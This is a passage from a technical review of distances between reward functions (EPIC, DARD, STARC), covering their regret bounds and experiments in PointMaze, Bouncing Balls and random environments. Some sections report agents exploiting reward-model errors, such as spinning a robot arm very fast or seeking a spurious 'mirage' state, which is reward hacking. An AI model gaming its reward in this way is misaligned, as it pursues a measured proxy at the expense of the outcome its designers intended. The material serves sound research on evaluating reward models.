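K is at least 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Under uniform coverage it is at most |S|²|A|, the number of ways to combine a state, an action and a next state. K reaches this bound on the agent's first move if the starting state, action and next state are all fixed. On a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, the bound is 40,000.

Some limit on regret holds without any theorem. If ‖R‖∞ is the largest absolute reward, every return lies between −‖R‖∞/(1 − γ) and ‖R‖∞/(1 − γ), so no regret can exceed 2‖R‖∞/(1 − γ). EPIC's bound is tighter than this only if

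d < ‖R‖∞ / (8K‖R‖₂).

For a reward that is always 1 or −1, the two norms are equal and the threshold is 0.125/K. With perfect coverage (K = 1), the canonical rewards would need a correlation above about 0.97, and a distance of 0.27, like that between Path and Cliff, would be too large. With K = 40,000, the distance would have to be below about 0.000003. This comparison is arithmetic based on the theorem and does not appear in the paper.

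Sparse rewards raise the threshold for a given K, but a good policy concentrates on the rewarded transitions, which raises K and can cancel the gain. If a reward is 1 or −1 on a hundredth of the coverage and 0 elsewhere, ‖R‖₂ is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 1.25/K. But if the policy is certain to make one of the rewarded transitions at some step, K is at least 100, and the threshold falls back to 0.0125 or less.

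One reason to cover only plausible transitions is that leaving impossible ones out of the coverage distribution lowers K. The 10 × 10 grid has fewer than 400 possible moves, so uniform coverage of those moves alone would keep K below 400. However, steps 1 and 3 of the proof assume that the coverage distribution draws s, a and s' independently, from the same distributions that canonicalisation uses. The proof as written therefore does not apply when the coverage distribution comes from recorded transitions, as it commonly does.

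The bound rarely gives a useful numerical estimate of regret, but it implies that regret goes to zero as the distance does. Under uniform coverage, the ceiling on K does not depend on the dynamics, so this also holds in untested deployment environments.

#### Continuous spaces

In a continuous space, K may not exist, because an optimal policy may follow a path that has zero probability under the coverage distribution, such as a line across a plane. Changing the rewards along that path, by any amount, would not affect the EPIC distance.

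Gleave and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the rewards are Lipschitz, which means that the rewards of two transitions differ by at most L times the distance between the transitions. The upper bound on regret becomes

16‖R‖₂ [αd/(1 − γ) + L(B₀ + γB₁ + γ²B₂ + …)].

B_t measures how far the policies' transitions at step t lie from the coverage distribution. It is a relaxed form of the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. In the relaxed form, each part of the coverage distribution can count for up to α times its probability, with α ≥ 1. A larger α lowers B_t but increases the factor multiplying the EPIC distance in the bound. If K exists and α = K, no probability has to move, so every B_t is zero and the bound reduces to the finite bound.

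The theorem defines L for the original rewards, but the proof applies it to the canonicalised and scaled ones. Only the proof's version works, because under the theorem's definition, doubling both rewards would quadruple the last term but only double the regret.

The B terms remain even when d is zero, so this bound alone allows some regret between equivalent rewards. A further theorem rules this out for bounded spaces in which the coverage density never falls below some positive number, provided the policies' transitions don't concentrate on single points. If two Lipschitz rewards differ a lot at one point, they also differ in a neighbourhood of that point. That neighbourhood has some coverage, so the distance cannot be close to zero.

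### Low average error with high regret

Step 2 of the EPIC proof also applies to ordinary prediction error. If a reward model's average absolute error over some data distribution is e, its regret is at most 2Ke/(1 − γ). The guarantee again depends on K, which depends on the data.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study reward models that have low error on the data distribution but produce a policy with large regret. They call this an error-regret mismatch and attribute it mainly to distributional shift, since an optimised policy visits different transitions from those in the data. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but that for any fixed expected test error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch.

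These results are compatible because they fix different things in advance. If the data distribution is fixed and gives some weight to every transition, K has an upper limit, so a small enough error makes the bound small. But if the error is fixed first, one can choose a data distribution that rarely includes the transitions where the model is wrong.

Suppose a reward model is correct except that it assigns 10 instead of 0 to one action that leaves the agent in the same state. If that transition makes up one in a thousand of the data, the average error is 0.01. With γ = 0.95, a policy that repeats the action forever has a return of 10/0.05 = 200 under the model and 0 under the ground truth. If the best policy earns a true reward of 1 per step, the regret is 1/0.05 = 20.

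Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist even when developers penalise the policy for moving far from a reference policy. This penalty is commonly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a policy is trained on a reward model fitted to human judgements. Their theorems establish that bad data distributions exist, but not how often they occur in practice. Reward distances are also averages over a chosen distribution, so a serious error on a rare transition barely changes them.

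### Why no distance gives a lower bound everywhere

EPIC's theorem bounds regret from above, but Gleave and colleagues argue that no reward distance can bound it from below in every environment. Their example is an environment that moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action. All policies then have the same expected return, so the regret is zero however much the rewards differ.

The argument requires rewards that depend only on the state, because policies could still earn different amounts if the reward also depended on the action. But one counterexample with state-based rewards is enough to rule out a general lower bound. If a distance ignores the dynamics, its value for two state-based rewards must be the same in this environment as in one where the agent controls where it goes.

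STARC distances avoid the problem because they use the dynamics. In the random-jump environment, canonicalisation turns every state-based reward into zero, so the distance between any two of them is zero.

### STARC's upper and lower bounds

*STARC* calls a distance sound if it gives an upper bound of a particular form. There must be a constant U such that, whenever R̂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as policy π₁,

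G_R(π₁) − G_R(π₂) ≤ U × (max G_R − min G_R) × d(R, R̂).

The maximum and minimum are over all policies. If π₁ is the policy before training on R̂ and π₂ is the policy afterwards, the left side is the true return lost through training. Unlike the original EPIC theorem, this result covers training that stops short of the optimum.

A distance is complete if it gives a matching lower bound. For some positive constant L (unrelated to the Lipschitz constant), any two rewards must have a pair of policies such that R̂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, but moving from π₁ to π₂ loses at least

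L × (max G_R − min G_R) × d(R, R̂).

The definition also requires a distance of zero between two rewards if, under each of them, all policies have the same expected return. *STARC* proves that all its distances are sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions.

Completeness guarantees that a harmful pair of policies exists, but it does not guarantee that training will produce it. In the example with A, B and C, the regret between optimal policies is zero. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, with true returns of 2, 1 and 0 and learned returns of 2, 0 and 1. A policy that chooses A or B with equal probability has a true return of 1.5 and a learned return of 1. Always choosing C also has a learned return of 1, but its true return is 0. Moving from the mixed policy to C therefore loses 1.5 out of a possible 2 in true return, while the learned return stays the same.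 A complete distance must account for this worst case, even if an optimiser that reaches A would never encounter it.

#### The geometry behind the proof

A policy can be represented by a list of how often it makes each possible transition, with later steps discounted by γ. Its return is the sum of the entries in this list, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. A reward therefore acts as a direction in the space of such lists, and a policy's return depends on how far its list lies in that direction.

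If R and R̂ point the same way, any move that improves one improves the other. If there is an angle between them, a move at right angles to R̂ can lower the true return without changing the learned return, and a larger angle permits a larger loss. There is always room for such a move because the lists that real policies can produce form a solid shape with flat faces, and a small ball fits inside it. Every STARC distance stays within constant multiples of this angle, measured after projecting both rewards onto the space that the shape occupies, so the distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below.

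The constants U and L depend on the environment and the chosen norms, and *STARC* proves only that they exist. L depends partly on the size of the ball, which may be tiny. Converting a STARC distance of 0.3 into a percentage of lost return therefore requires working out the constants for that environment.

*STARC* also proves that any two sound and complete distances stay within constant multiples of each other, and concludes that no one should expect to improve on its distances substantially. Even so, the choice between two similar reward models can depend on which of these distances is used. Suppose one distance always lies between half and twice another. Two models at 0.2 and 0.3 under the first could then be at 0.4 and 0.15 under the second, which reverses their order.

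### Why EPIC is not sound

*STARC* extends EPIC's upper bound on regret to every pair of policies, but also proves that EPIC is not sound in any environment. These results are consistent because the bound and the definition of soundness compare regret with different quantities. EPIC's bound is proportional to ‖R‖₂, the typical size of a reward. Soundness requires a bound proportional to the range of returns that policies can achieve, which can be tiny even when individual rewards are huge.

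The two-button environment, where the agent can't influence whether it lands in x or y, illustrates this. Let R give 1 for the left button and 0 for the right, and let R̂ do the opposite. Both also add 5 for landing in y and subtract 5 for landing in x. The agent controls only which button it presses, so the best policy under R̂ is the worst under R, and its regret is the entire range of returns, 1/(1 − γ).

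Under uniform coverage, the two canonical rewards have a correlation of 0.98, and the EPIC distance is 0.10. Raising the bonus from 5 to 50 reduces the EPIC distance to 0.01, while the regret stays the same. DARD gives the same values as EPIC in this environment, so it isn't sound either. VAL averages out the bonuses, which leaves two exactly opposite rewards. Their STARC distance with L₂ norms is 2, the maximum.

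EPIC's upper bound holds throughout. If the agent starts in either state with equal probability, K is 2. As the bonus grows, ‖R‖₂ rises about as fast as the distance falls, so the bound stays near 16/(1 − γ), sixteen times the actual regret.

*STARC* argues that loss should be judged relative to the range of possible returns. A loss of 1 is trivial if returns range over 1,000 and nearly total if they range over 1.1. This is persuasive for a fixed environment, but the range depends on the dynamics. If the dynamics changed so that the left button always led to x and the right button always led to y, R would give −4 for left and 5 for right, and R̂ would give −5 and 6. Both rewards would then favour the right button, which fits EPIC's small distance but not the STARC distance of 2. EPIC's weaker guarantee may therefore be more useful when the deployment environment is unknown.

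This defence does not apply to every large EPIC distance. *STARC* gives a pair of rewards that rank all policies in the same order in every environment but still have a positive EPIC distance. Only one action in one state earns anything. R gives that action 1 if the agent stays put and a small amount ε if it moves to a second state, while R̂ swaps these amounts. Under either reward, a policy's return is proportional to how often it takes that action, so the two rewards order policies identically. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.5, uniform coverage and ε close to zero, the EPIC distance is about 0.80. EPIC therefore gives no lower bound on worst-case regret, even when the worst case is taken over all possible dynamics.

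### A test on random environments

The theorems concern worst cases. To test how closely distances follow regret in more typical cases, *STARC* compares the two on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments. Each environment has 32 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95. An action can lead to about five states on average. The researchers kept this number low because the agent's choice of action would hardly matter if every action could lead to almost any state.

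For each pair, they drew the reward of every transition independently from a normal distribution, then randomly rescaled, shifted, shaped or thinned out some of the rewards. Two rewards made this way are almost always unrelated, so the researchers moved from one to the other in 16 equal steps and compared the starting reward with the reward at each step. This gave them similar pairs as well as distant ones.

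Environments this small can be solved without trial-and-error learning. The researchers used value iteration, an algorithm that computes optimal policies from the known dynamics, to find the best and worst policies under each reward. They then estimated returns from 32 simulated episodes, one from each starting state. Their regret measure is the average of the loss under R from using R̂'s optimal policy and the loss under R̂ from using R's, each divided by the range of possible returns.

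They tested 223 measures, built by combining different canonicalisations with different norms for the normalising and measuring steps. Besides L₁ and L₂, they used L∞, which takes the largest absolute value, and versions of all three that weight each transition by its probability. The table gives correlations with regret. Its last two columns cover every tested combination of norms that includes a normalising step.

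| Canonicalisation | L₂ for both steps | L₁ for both steps | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | −0.048 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.052 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.095 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | −0.044 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 | 0.873 |

With L₂ norms, which EPIC and DARD originally used, a linear fit on the distance accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret for EPIC, 73% for STARC and 38% without canonicalisation (these are the squared correlations). VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms, including those without normalisation.

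The choice of norms matters as much as the choice of canonicalisation. EPIC's correlation drops from 0.778 to 0.052 when its rewards are normalised with the weighted L∞ norm and compared with the unweighted one. This is probably because the weighted norm scales rewards by transitions that can happen, while the unweighted norm measures the largest gap on any transition, often an impossible one. VAL gives all next states of an action the same value, so it has no such outliers. Its correlations still vary with the norms, from 0.707 to 0.873, although these distances all have the same theoretical guarantees.

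The measure with the highest correlation, 0.876, is not a STARC distance. It removes shaping but not S'-redistribution, normalises with L₁ and measures distance with weighted L₁. DARD reaches 0.861 with the same norms. *STARC* suggests that weighting by probability may have much the same effect as removing S'-redistribution, since it gives impossible transitions no weight and unlikely ones little. If so, much of VAL's lead over the original EPIC and DARD comes from using information about which transitions can happen. EPIC can gain some of that advantage from weighted norms, but then it also depends on the dynamics.

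The design of the test probably favours VAL. Because the researchers drew the reward for each next state independently, the rewards contain a lot of variation that averages out within each action, and VAL is the only canonicalisation in the test that removes it. They also measured regret under the same dynamics that VAL used, so EPIC could not benefit from being independent of the dynamics. The minimal canonicalisation, which gives STARC's tightest regret bounds, required too much computation to include.

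The rewards were random, not learned, so they lack the error patterns of a neural network, which tends to make related errors on similar states and is often least accurate on transitions missing from its training data. The regret is calculated for exactly optimal policies, so the correlations leave out the effects of limited training, random seeds and shaping that speeds up or slows down learning. The reward pairs also range from nearly identical to unrelated, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

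## EPIC distance and policy return in the PointMaze experiments

Gleave and colleagues first checked EPIC on hand-designed rewards, where their sampled estimates of the distance were close to zero for pairs they knew to be equivalent. They then tested it on learned rewards by training neural networks to learn the reward for a simulated maze. They measured each network's EPIC distance from the ground-truth reward and then trained policies on each learned reward.

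### Hand-designed rewards in PointMass

In PointMass, the agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. The sparse reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere. The dense reward adds shaping based on the agent's distance from the origin. Both come in two versions, with and without a penalty for accelerating. The coverage distribution came from a policy that takes random actions.

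The sparse and dense rewards are equivalent, so the distance between them should be 0. EPIC gave less than 0.001, while NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56 for one such pair. ERC's error comes from the varying start states, and NPEC's comes from gradient descent stopping too early.

NPEC did worse still on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, where its estimates often exceeded 1, its theoretical maximum. ERC gave reasonable results there because all the rewards had similar shaping. Some of the Hopper rewards were for running and others for backflips, each either forward or backward. EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflip reward, as if they were uncorrelated, but ERC gave a smaller distance when both rewards favoured the same direction.

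These checks involved no policy training. They show that EPIC's estimates are accurate for known equivalences, but not that the distance predicts return.

### The PointMaze study

PointMaze comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced AIRL. The agent is a point mass that must get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues compared the ground truth with four learned rewards and one that they built by hand:

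- The regression model learned from numerical reward labels.
- The preference model learned from comparisons between trajectories five steps long.
- The state-only AIRL model learned from 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations and took only the state into account.
- The state-action AIRL model learned from the same kind of demonstrations and also took the action into account.
- Mirage, the hand-built reward, equals the ground truth except near one "mirage" state, where it pays more than at the true goal.

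All the training data came from the ground truth, so the labels had no human error. AIRL's results varied a lot between runs, so the researchers ran it five times and kept the run with the highest true return.

The PointMaze experiments used three coverage distributions to measure each distance. One came from a policy taking random actions, another from an expert policy, and the third from a mixture that switched between the two with probability 0.05 at each step.

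They then trained new policies on each reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for a million steps and with nine random seeds. They did this in the original maze and in a test maze whose wall was moved, so that a policy from the original maze would run straight into it. The table gives EPIC distances from the ground-truth reward, multiplied by 1,000, and mean returns under the ground-truth reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

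| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| State-only AIRL | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| State-action AIRL | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
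| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC distance clearly separates the learned rewards that produce good policies from those that don't. The regression and preference models are at most 0.1 from the ground truth, and policies trained on them do about as well as policies trained on the ground truth. The AIRL rewards are at least 0.4 away, and policies trained on them fail. Under random coverage, the state-action AIRL reward's distance of 0.776 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.2, so its canonical form tends to be lower where the ground truth's canonical form is higher.

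The same separation appears in the test maze, even though all the distances use data from the training maze. This is evidence that EPIC can predict return in a changed environment, though the change was mild, since only the wall moved.

#### Ranking the rewards

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. In the next table, 1 means that a smaller distance always goes with a higher return, and −1 means the opposite. The values are calculated from the published means and exclude the ground truth.

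| Rewards and maze | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four learned rewards, training maze | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Four learned rewards and Mirage, training maze | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Four learned rewards, test maze | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Four learned rewards and Mirage, test maze | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The perfect scores in the top row are based on only four rewards, two good and two bad, so a measure that ordered each pair at random would produce them one time in four. The nine seeds don't reduce that chance, because they repeat the policy training and not the reward learning.

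The returns in the training maze do not show which of the two good models is better, so they cannot confirm EPIC's ordering of them. The 95% confidence interval for the regression model's return, −6.26 to −4.70, contains the preference model's entire interval, −5.90 to −5.26.

In the test maze, the order by return is exactly the reverse of what EPIC distance predicts. The preference model has the highest return, followed by the regression model and then the ground truth. The preference model's interval, from −5.22 to −4.88, does not overlap with the ground truth's, from −7.14 to −5.82. No policy can have a higher ground-truth return than a policy that is optimal for the ground truth, so PPO must not have found an optimal policy when it trained on the true reward. The preference model was probably easier to learn from, which EPIC could not have predicted because it ignores shaping.

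ERC and NPEC also separated the good learned rewards from the bad ones in this maze. Under the mixture, NPEC ranked all five rewards correctly for the training maze, while EPIC and ERC placed Mirage slightly closer to the ground truth than state-only AIRL. NPEC's confidence intervals for those two rewards overlap, so its perfect ranking may be luck. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that EPIC predicts return better than the baselines when coverage is good; its advantage here is that it depends less on coverage.

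#### Distance and regret during training

Gleave and colleagues also saved each reward model at several points during its training. They measured the distance of each saved version under the mixture and trained a policy on it to find the regret. Distance and regret followed each other closely. Both soon fell to low values for the regression and preference models, but fell more slowly and less steadily for the AIRL models.

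These curves add many more rewards to the comparison, but successive versions of one network are not independent. Distance and regret would both fall as an untrained network learned the task, even if EPIC could not distinguish two versions of similar quality. The curves are therefore further evidence that EPIC can separate good rewards from bad ones, but weaker evidence that it can rank similar ones.

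### Mirage and the choice of coverage

The mirage state is far from where the agent starts and on the other side of the wall, so a random policy seldom reaches it. The expert almost never goes there because it isn't on the way to the goal. Under expert coverage, Mirage's EPIC distance from the ground truth is 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance between the ground truth and itself. Under random coverage, its distance is 0.017 (a very imprecise estimate), still lower than that of every learned reward. Yet policies trained on Mirage do about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward.

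The mixture reveals the fault because the expert's actions often take the agent around the wall, and the random actions then make it stray from the goal. Mirage's EPIC distance rises to 0.397, close to that of state-only AIRL.

Gleave and colleagues reply that every black-box test, including the rollout method, is predictive only for the transitions it visits. That is true, but the rollout method did catch Mirage, with a return of −30.4. Policy training maximizes the learned reward, so it tends to find the errors that most affect the policy. A coverage distribution chosen in advance includes those errors only by luck or foresight. Someone who didn't know about the mirage state could not have told from the distances that the mixture covered enough and the random policy did not.

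The mixture also needs an expert, which the researchers trained with PPO on the ground-truth reward. For a benchmark, the expert only has to be trained once and can then be reused for every reward model.

#### How much the distances vary

EPIC distances were fairly stable across the three coverage distributions, except for Mirage's. Each learned reward's distance changed by less than a factor of two, and the ranking of the learned rewards stayed the same. Measured by NPEC, state-only AIRL was 96 times as far from the ground truth as the preference model under random coverage, but only twice as far under expert coverage. Measured by ERC, that ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

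The researchers then tried four coverage distributions that they expected to work badly:

- Shuffled coverage picks the state, the action and the next state independently from a random policy's data, so most of the transitions are impossible.
- Noise coverage draws states from a normal distribution and actions uniformly, without using the maze at all.
- Jail coverage keeps a random policy inside a square 0.09 wide, with the goal 0.5 away.
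- Wrong-corner coverage comes from a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal.

The table gives EPIC distances from the ground truth, again multiplied by 1,000.

| Coverage | Regression | Preferences | State-only AIRL | State-action AIRL | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 128 | 147 | 573 | 771 | 42.4 |
| Noise | 398 | 433 | 541 | 628 | 0.06 |
| Jail | 705 | 463 | 713 | 558 | 0.03 |
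| Wrong corner | 206 | 349 | 710 | 669 | 0.05 |

In the paper's figures, EPIC's ranking changes under two of these distributions, jail and wrong corner, although the paper states that it changes under only one. NPEC's ranking also changes under two. ERC needs whole trajectories, so it applies only to jail and wrong corner, and its ranking changes under both.

The change under wrong-corner coverage is minor, because only the two AIRL rewards swap ranks and the good models are still much closer to the ground truth. Jail coverage is a more serious problem because it gives the regression model, which trains good policies, about the same distance as an uncorrelated reward. The true reward probably varies so little within such a small square that the model's small errors dominate the correlation.

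Impossible transitions mattered less in this maze, since the learned rewards kept the same order under both shuffled and noise coverage. This may be partly because the true reward depends only on the current state and action. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives this as a reason why EPIC does well on Point Maze, since the learned models tend to ignore the next state, so an impossible one makes little difference.

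#### Learned rewards with the same fault

Mirage is artificial, but Tien, He and colleagues found a similar fault in learned rewards in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained reward models on up to 52,326 preferences in three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. With the largest dataset, the models predicted between 93% and 98% of unseen preferences correctly, but policies trained on them did badly. On the arm task, they averaged a true return of −42.7, compared with −5.6 for policies trained on the true reward.

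In the preference data, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward. The reward model learned this correlation, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast, which hardly ever happened in the data. The reward model gave this behaviour an average return of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. The optimiser had therefore succeeded in maximising the learned reward, and the fault was in the reward model.

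Tien and colleagues also added several kinds of noise to the preferences, such as flipping one label in ten at random, and policy performance dropped sharply. They then measured EPIC distances under two coverage distributions. On transitions from the reward-learning data, models trained on noisy preferences were closer to the ground truth than those trained on clean ones, so EPIC ranked the models that produced worse policies higher. On transitions from policy training, the models trained on clean preferences were closer, which matched policy performance.

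This is a practical problem for direct comparison, because the reward-learning data is the coverage distribution researchers are most likely to have. Collecting transitions from policy training requires training the policies that direct comparison is supposed to make unnecessary. The PointMaze study does not rule out the same problem, because its regression and preference models learned from batches drawn from the coverage distributions used to measure EPIC.

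### Good generators and failed retraining

AIRL trains a policy, called the generator, alongside each reward it learns. In the training maze, the generator had a true return of −5.43 for the state-only reward and −5.05 for the state-action reward. The latter is slightly better than the −5.19 of policies trained on the ground-truth reward. But new policies trained on the same two learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, respectively.

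New policies trained on the AIRL rewards failed even in the original maze, and EPIC's large distances correctly indicated this failure. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions that the generator makes but not on those of a policy starting from scratch. The result conflicts with the claim by Fu and colleagues that AIRL recovers rewards that still work when the dynamics change.

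Some of the failure may be due to PPO, which Gleave and colleagues used both to recover the reward and to train a new policy on it. PPO learns only from transitions that its current policy has just produced, while another algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), also reuses older ones. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that PPO is better for the first stage and SAC for the second. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the same combination for transferring rewards between PointMaze layouts.

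PPO solved the maze when it trained on the true reward, and the EPIC distances, which do not depend on how well PPO optimises the AIRL rewards, were large. Both results suggest that the problem lies in the learned rewards rather than in PPO. Scoring the generator and the fresh policy with the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did for their policies, would test this more directly. If the generator scored higher, PPO would have missed a policy with a higher learned reward, but if the fresh policy did, the learned reward would be at fault.

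McKinney and colleagues show how such a reward can go wrong in a setting simple enough to inspect, a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall that has a two-cell gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside half. The policy trained alongside the reward model spent most of its time there, so the preference data contained little information about the outside half. The reward model accidentally assigned high rewards to some outside cells. In some runs, a newly trained policy went to those cells and earned almost nothing under the true reward.

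Averaging five reward networks fixed this. The networks make different mistakes where they have little data, so averaging shrinks the accidental high rewards. With averaging, every fresh policy did at least as well as the policy that had trained alongside the reward, whose own performance hardly changed.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* retrained policies on its repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, and the new policies were near-optimal. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used, so a reward can pass one retraining test and fail a longer one.

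### Later tests of EPIC against policies

Yu and colleagues state in their survey that a lower EPIC distance to the ground truth indicates a better reward model. The PointMaze experiments support this when the differences between learned rewards are large, but later experiments give reasons to doubt it when they are small.

McKinney and colleagues compared EPIC with retraining on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner. After the accompanying policy had trained for 400,000 steps, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the ground truth began to rise, but the true return of new policies computed from that reward did not fall. The researchers computed these policies by solving the grid, so failed training cannot explain the mismatch. The reward had become less like the ground truth in ways that did not affect what the agent did.

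*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) reports a similar case. Its EPIC results improved as the methods received more demonstrations, but one method's score differed sharply from the others. The paper attributes this to a limitation of EPIC, which can distinguish between rewards that lead to similar optimal policies.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a larger test, in which language models write reward functions as code. In each round, the language model proposes several rewards, the system trains a policy on each one, and the language model revises the best reward using the results. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward for four methods on ten robot-arm tasks and four simpler control tasks, with ten seeds and five rounds for each.

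The written rewards were much closer to the benchmark's reward than random ones. On the robot-arm tasks, the average EPIC distance was about 0.2 for three of the methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But distance did not predict which written rewards scored better. Its pooled rank correlation with benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the others, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. On the robot-arm tasks, the average distance rose slightly over the five rounds.

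This is a harder test than PointMaze because the researchers compared only the winner of each round, which left out most of the failures. It is more like choosing between the regression and preference models than choosing between either of them and AIRL. The coverage was also narrow, consisting of 1,024 transitions from a competent policy. Mirage looked perfect under this kind of coverage, so the distances may have missed errors that affected training. The benchmark score was the success rate on the robot-arm tasks and a physical quantity, such as the distance travelled, on the others. Because this score was not a return, even a reward equivalent to the benchmark's own would not necessarily have scored highest.

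## Learned rewards on which EPIC failed and DARD was introduced

EPIC separated good rewards from bad ones in PointMaze, where the true reward depends only on the current state and action. When a reward model also uses the next state, computing EPIC requires the model's outputs for transitions that can never happen. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues proposed another distance, DARD, and built two tests in which those outputs matter. EPIC did badly on both tests, and DARD did much better.

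### How impossible transitions distort EPIC

Let f(s) = E[R(s, A, S')] be the average reward for taking a random action in s and landing in a random state. EPIC's canonical form is then

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γf(s') − f(s) − constant,

which is R shaped with f as the potential.

Most of the transitions that f averages over are impossible, so a learned network's f can be badly wrong even if the network assigns almost perfect rewards to every real transition. Canonicalisation then adds the wrong potential to the rewards of the real transitions.

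For example, suppose an agent lives on a line of length 10 and can move at most 1 per step. Its reward model includes a spurious bonus of 0.01 times the squared distance between s and s'. This error is at most 0.01 on a move the agent can make, but a jump from one end to the other would earn a bonus of 1. If the random states are spread evenly along the line, the bonus adds 0.33 to f at the ends and 0.08 in the middle. With γ = 0.95, and ignoring the constant, the resulting potential raises the canonical reward for a step from 9 to 10 by 0.07 and lowers it for a step from 0 to 1 by 0.10, about ten times the original error.

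Rewards that depend on a single state avoid the problem. If the reward is R(s), then f(s) = R(s), and the canonical form reduces to γR(s') minus a constant. The EPIC distance between two such rewards depends only on their correlation over states, so the calculation involves no impossible jumps. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses EPIC in this setting. Its reward model is based on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and its tasks give a high reward in goal states and a low one elsewhere.

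The problem can be worse when the reference is also a learned network. Wulfe and colleagues suggest that developers who retrain a deployed reward model could measure the distance between the old and new versions, and inspect the new one closely if the distance is large. EPIC would query both networks on impossible transitions, where their outputs are arbitrary and may differ.

### Robustness or noise

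EPIC ignores the environment's dynamics so that its results will still apply if the dynamics change. However, Wulfe and colleagues argue that the reward a network assigns to an impossible transition, such as a household robot teleporting across a room, only adds error to the distance.

Part of the disagreement is about where the reward's values come from. A hand-written formula usually gives a meaningful value for any transition, possible or not, while a network's value for an impossible transition is an extrapolation. Even an arbitrary value can still matter, because the agent would receive it if the dynamics changed and the transition became possible. In that case, a large EPIC distance would have been a fair warning.

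However, EPIC cannot limit that warning to plausible changes in the dynamics. A stronger motor or an opened door would make a few new transitions possible, but EPIC also averages over every jump across the room, and there are far more of those. Wulfe and colleagues used the same dynamics to measure the distances and to train the policies, so their experiments could measure the harm from EPIC's independence from the dynamics but not the benefit.

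### The Bouncing Balls and Reacher experiments

In Bouncing Balls, the agent accelerates in two dimensions towards a goal while avoiding other moving balls. Reaching the goal earns a reward and moves both the agent and the goal to random new positions. EPIC pairs states at random, which makes every ball teleport at once. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm receives a bonus when its tip is near a target and penalties for distance and for large actions.

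The researchers measured the distance from the ground truth to five other rewards:

- The shaped reward adds a potential based on the distance to the goal.
- Feasibility, a hand-built control, equals the shaped reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones.
- The regression model is a network trained on numerical labels from the shaped reward.
- Regress OOD, a second control, is a similar network trained on randomly paired actions and next states, which matches the transitions that EPIC queries.
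- The preference model is a network trained on simulated preferences between trajectories.

The DARD experiments tested four hypotheses. The first was that EPIC predicts return poorly for learned rewards because it evaluates them on impossible transitions. The others were that DARD predicts return well while ignoring shaping, that it does so under different coverage distributions, and that it still works with an accurate learned transition model.

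The coverage distribution came from either a random policy or an expert trained with PPO. DARD predicted next states with a constant-velocity formula in Bouncing Balls and with the simulator in Reacher. A second version, DARD-L, predicted them with neural networks. The policies trained with PPO for 8 million steps in Bouncing Balls and 10 million in Reacher. The whole process, including data collection and reward learning, was repeated for each of five random seeds, so the results reflect more sources of chance than those from the nine PointMaze seeds.

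Some design choices made EPIC more likely to fail. In Bouncing Balls, the researchers gave the reward networks hand-picked features, including a squared distance between s and s', because they expected these to cause errors on impossible transitions. The Reacher networks received only the state, action and next state, as in the learned-reward experiments by Gleave and colleagues, so Reacher is the fairer test of EPIC. But the researchers adapted Reacher to suit DARD by adding the goal bonus and lengthening the time between states so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards.

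The tables give distances from the ground truth, multiplied by 1,000, with random coverage before the slash and expert coverage after it. "Raw" is the Pearson distance without canonicalisation. Returns are means under the ground-truth reward, with standard errors.

Bouncing Balls:

| Reward | DARD | EPIC | Raw | Return |
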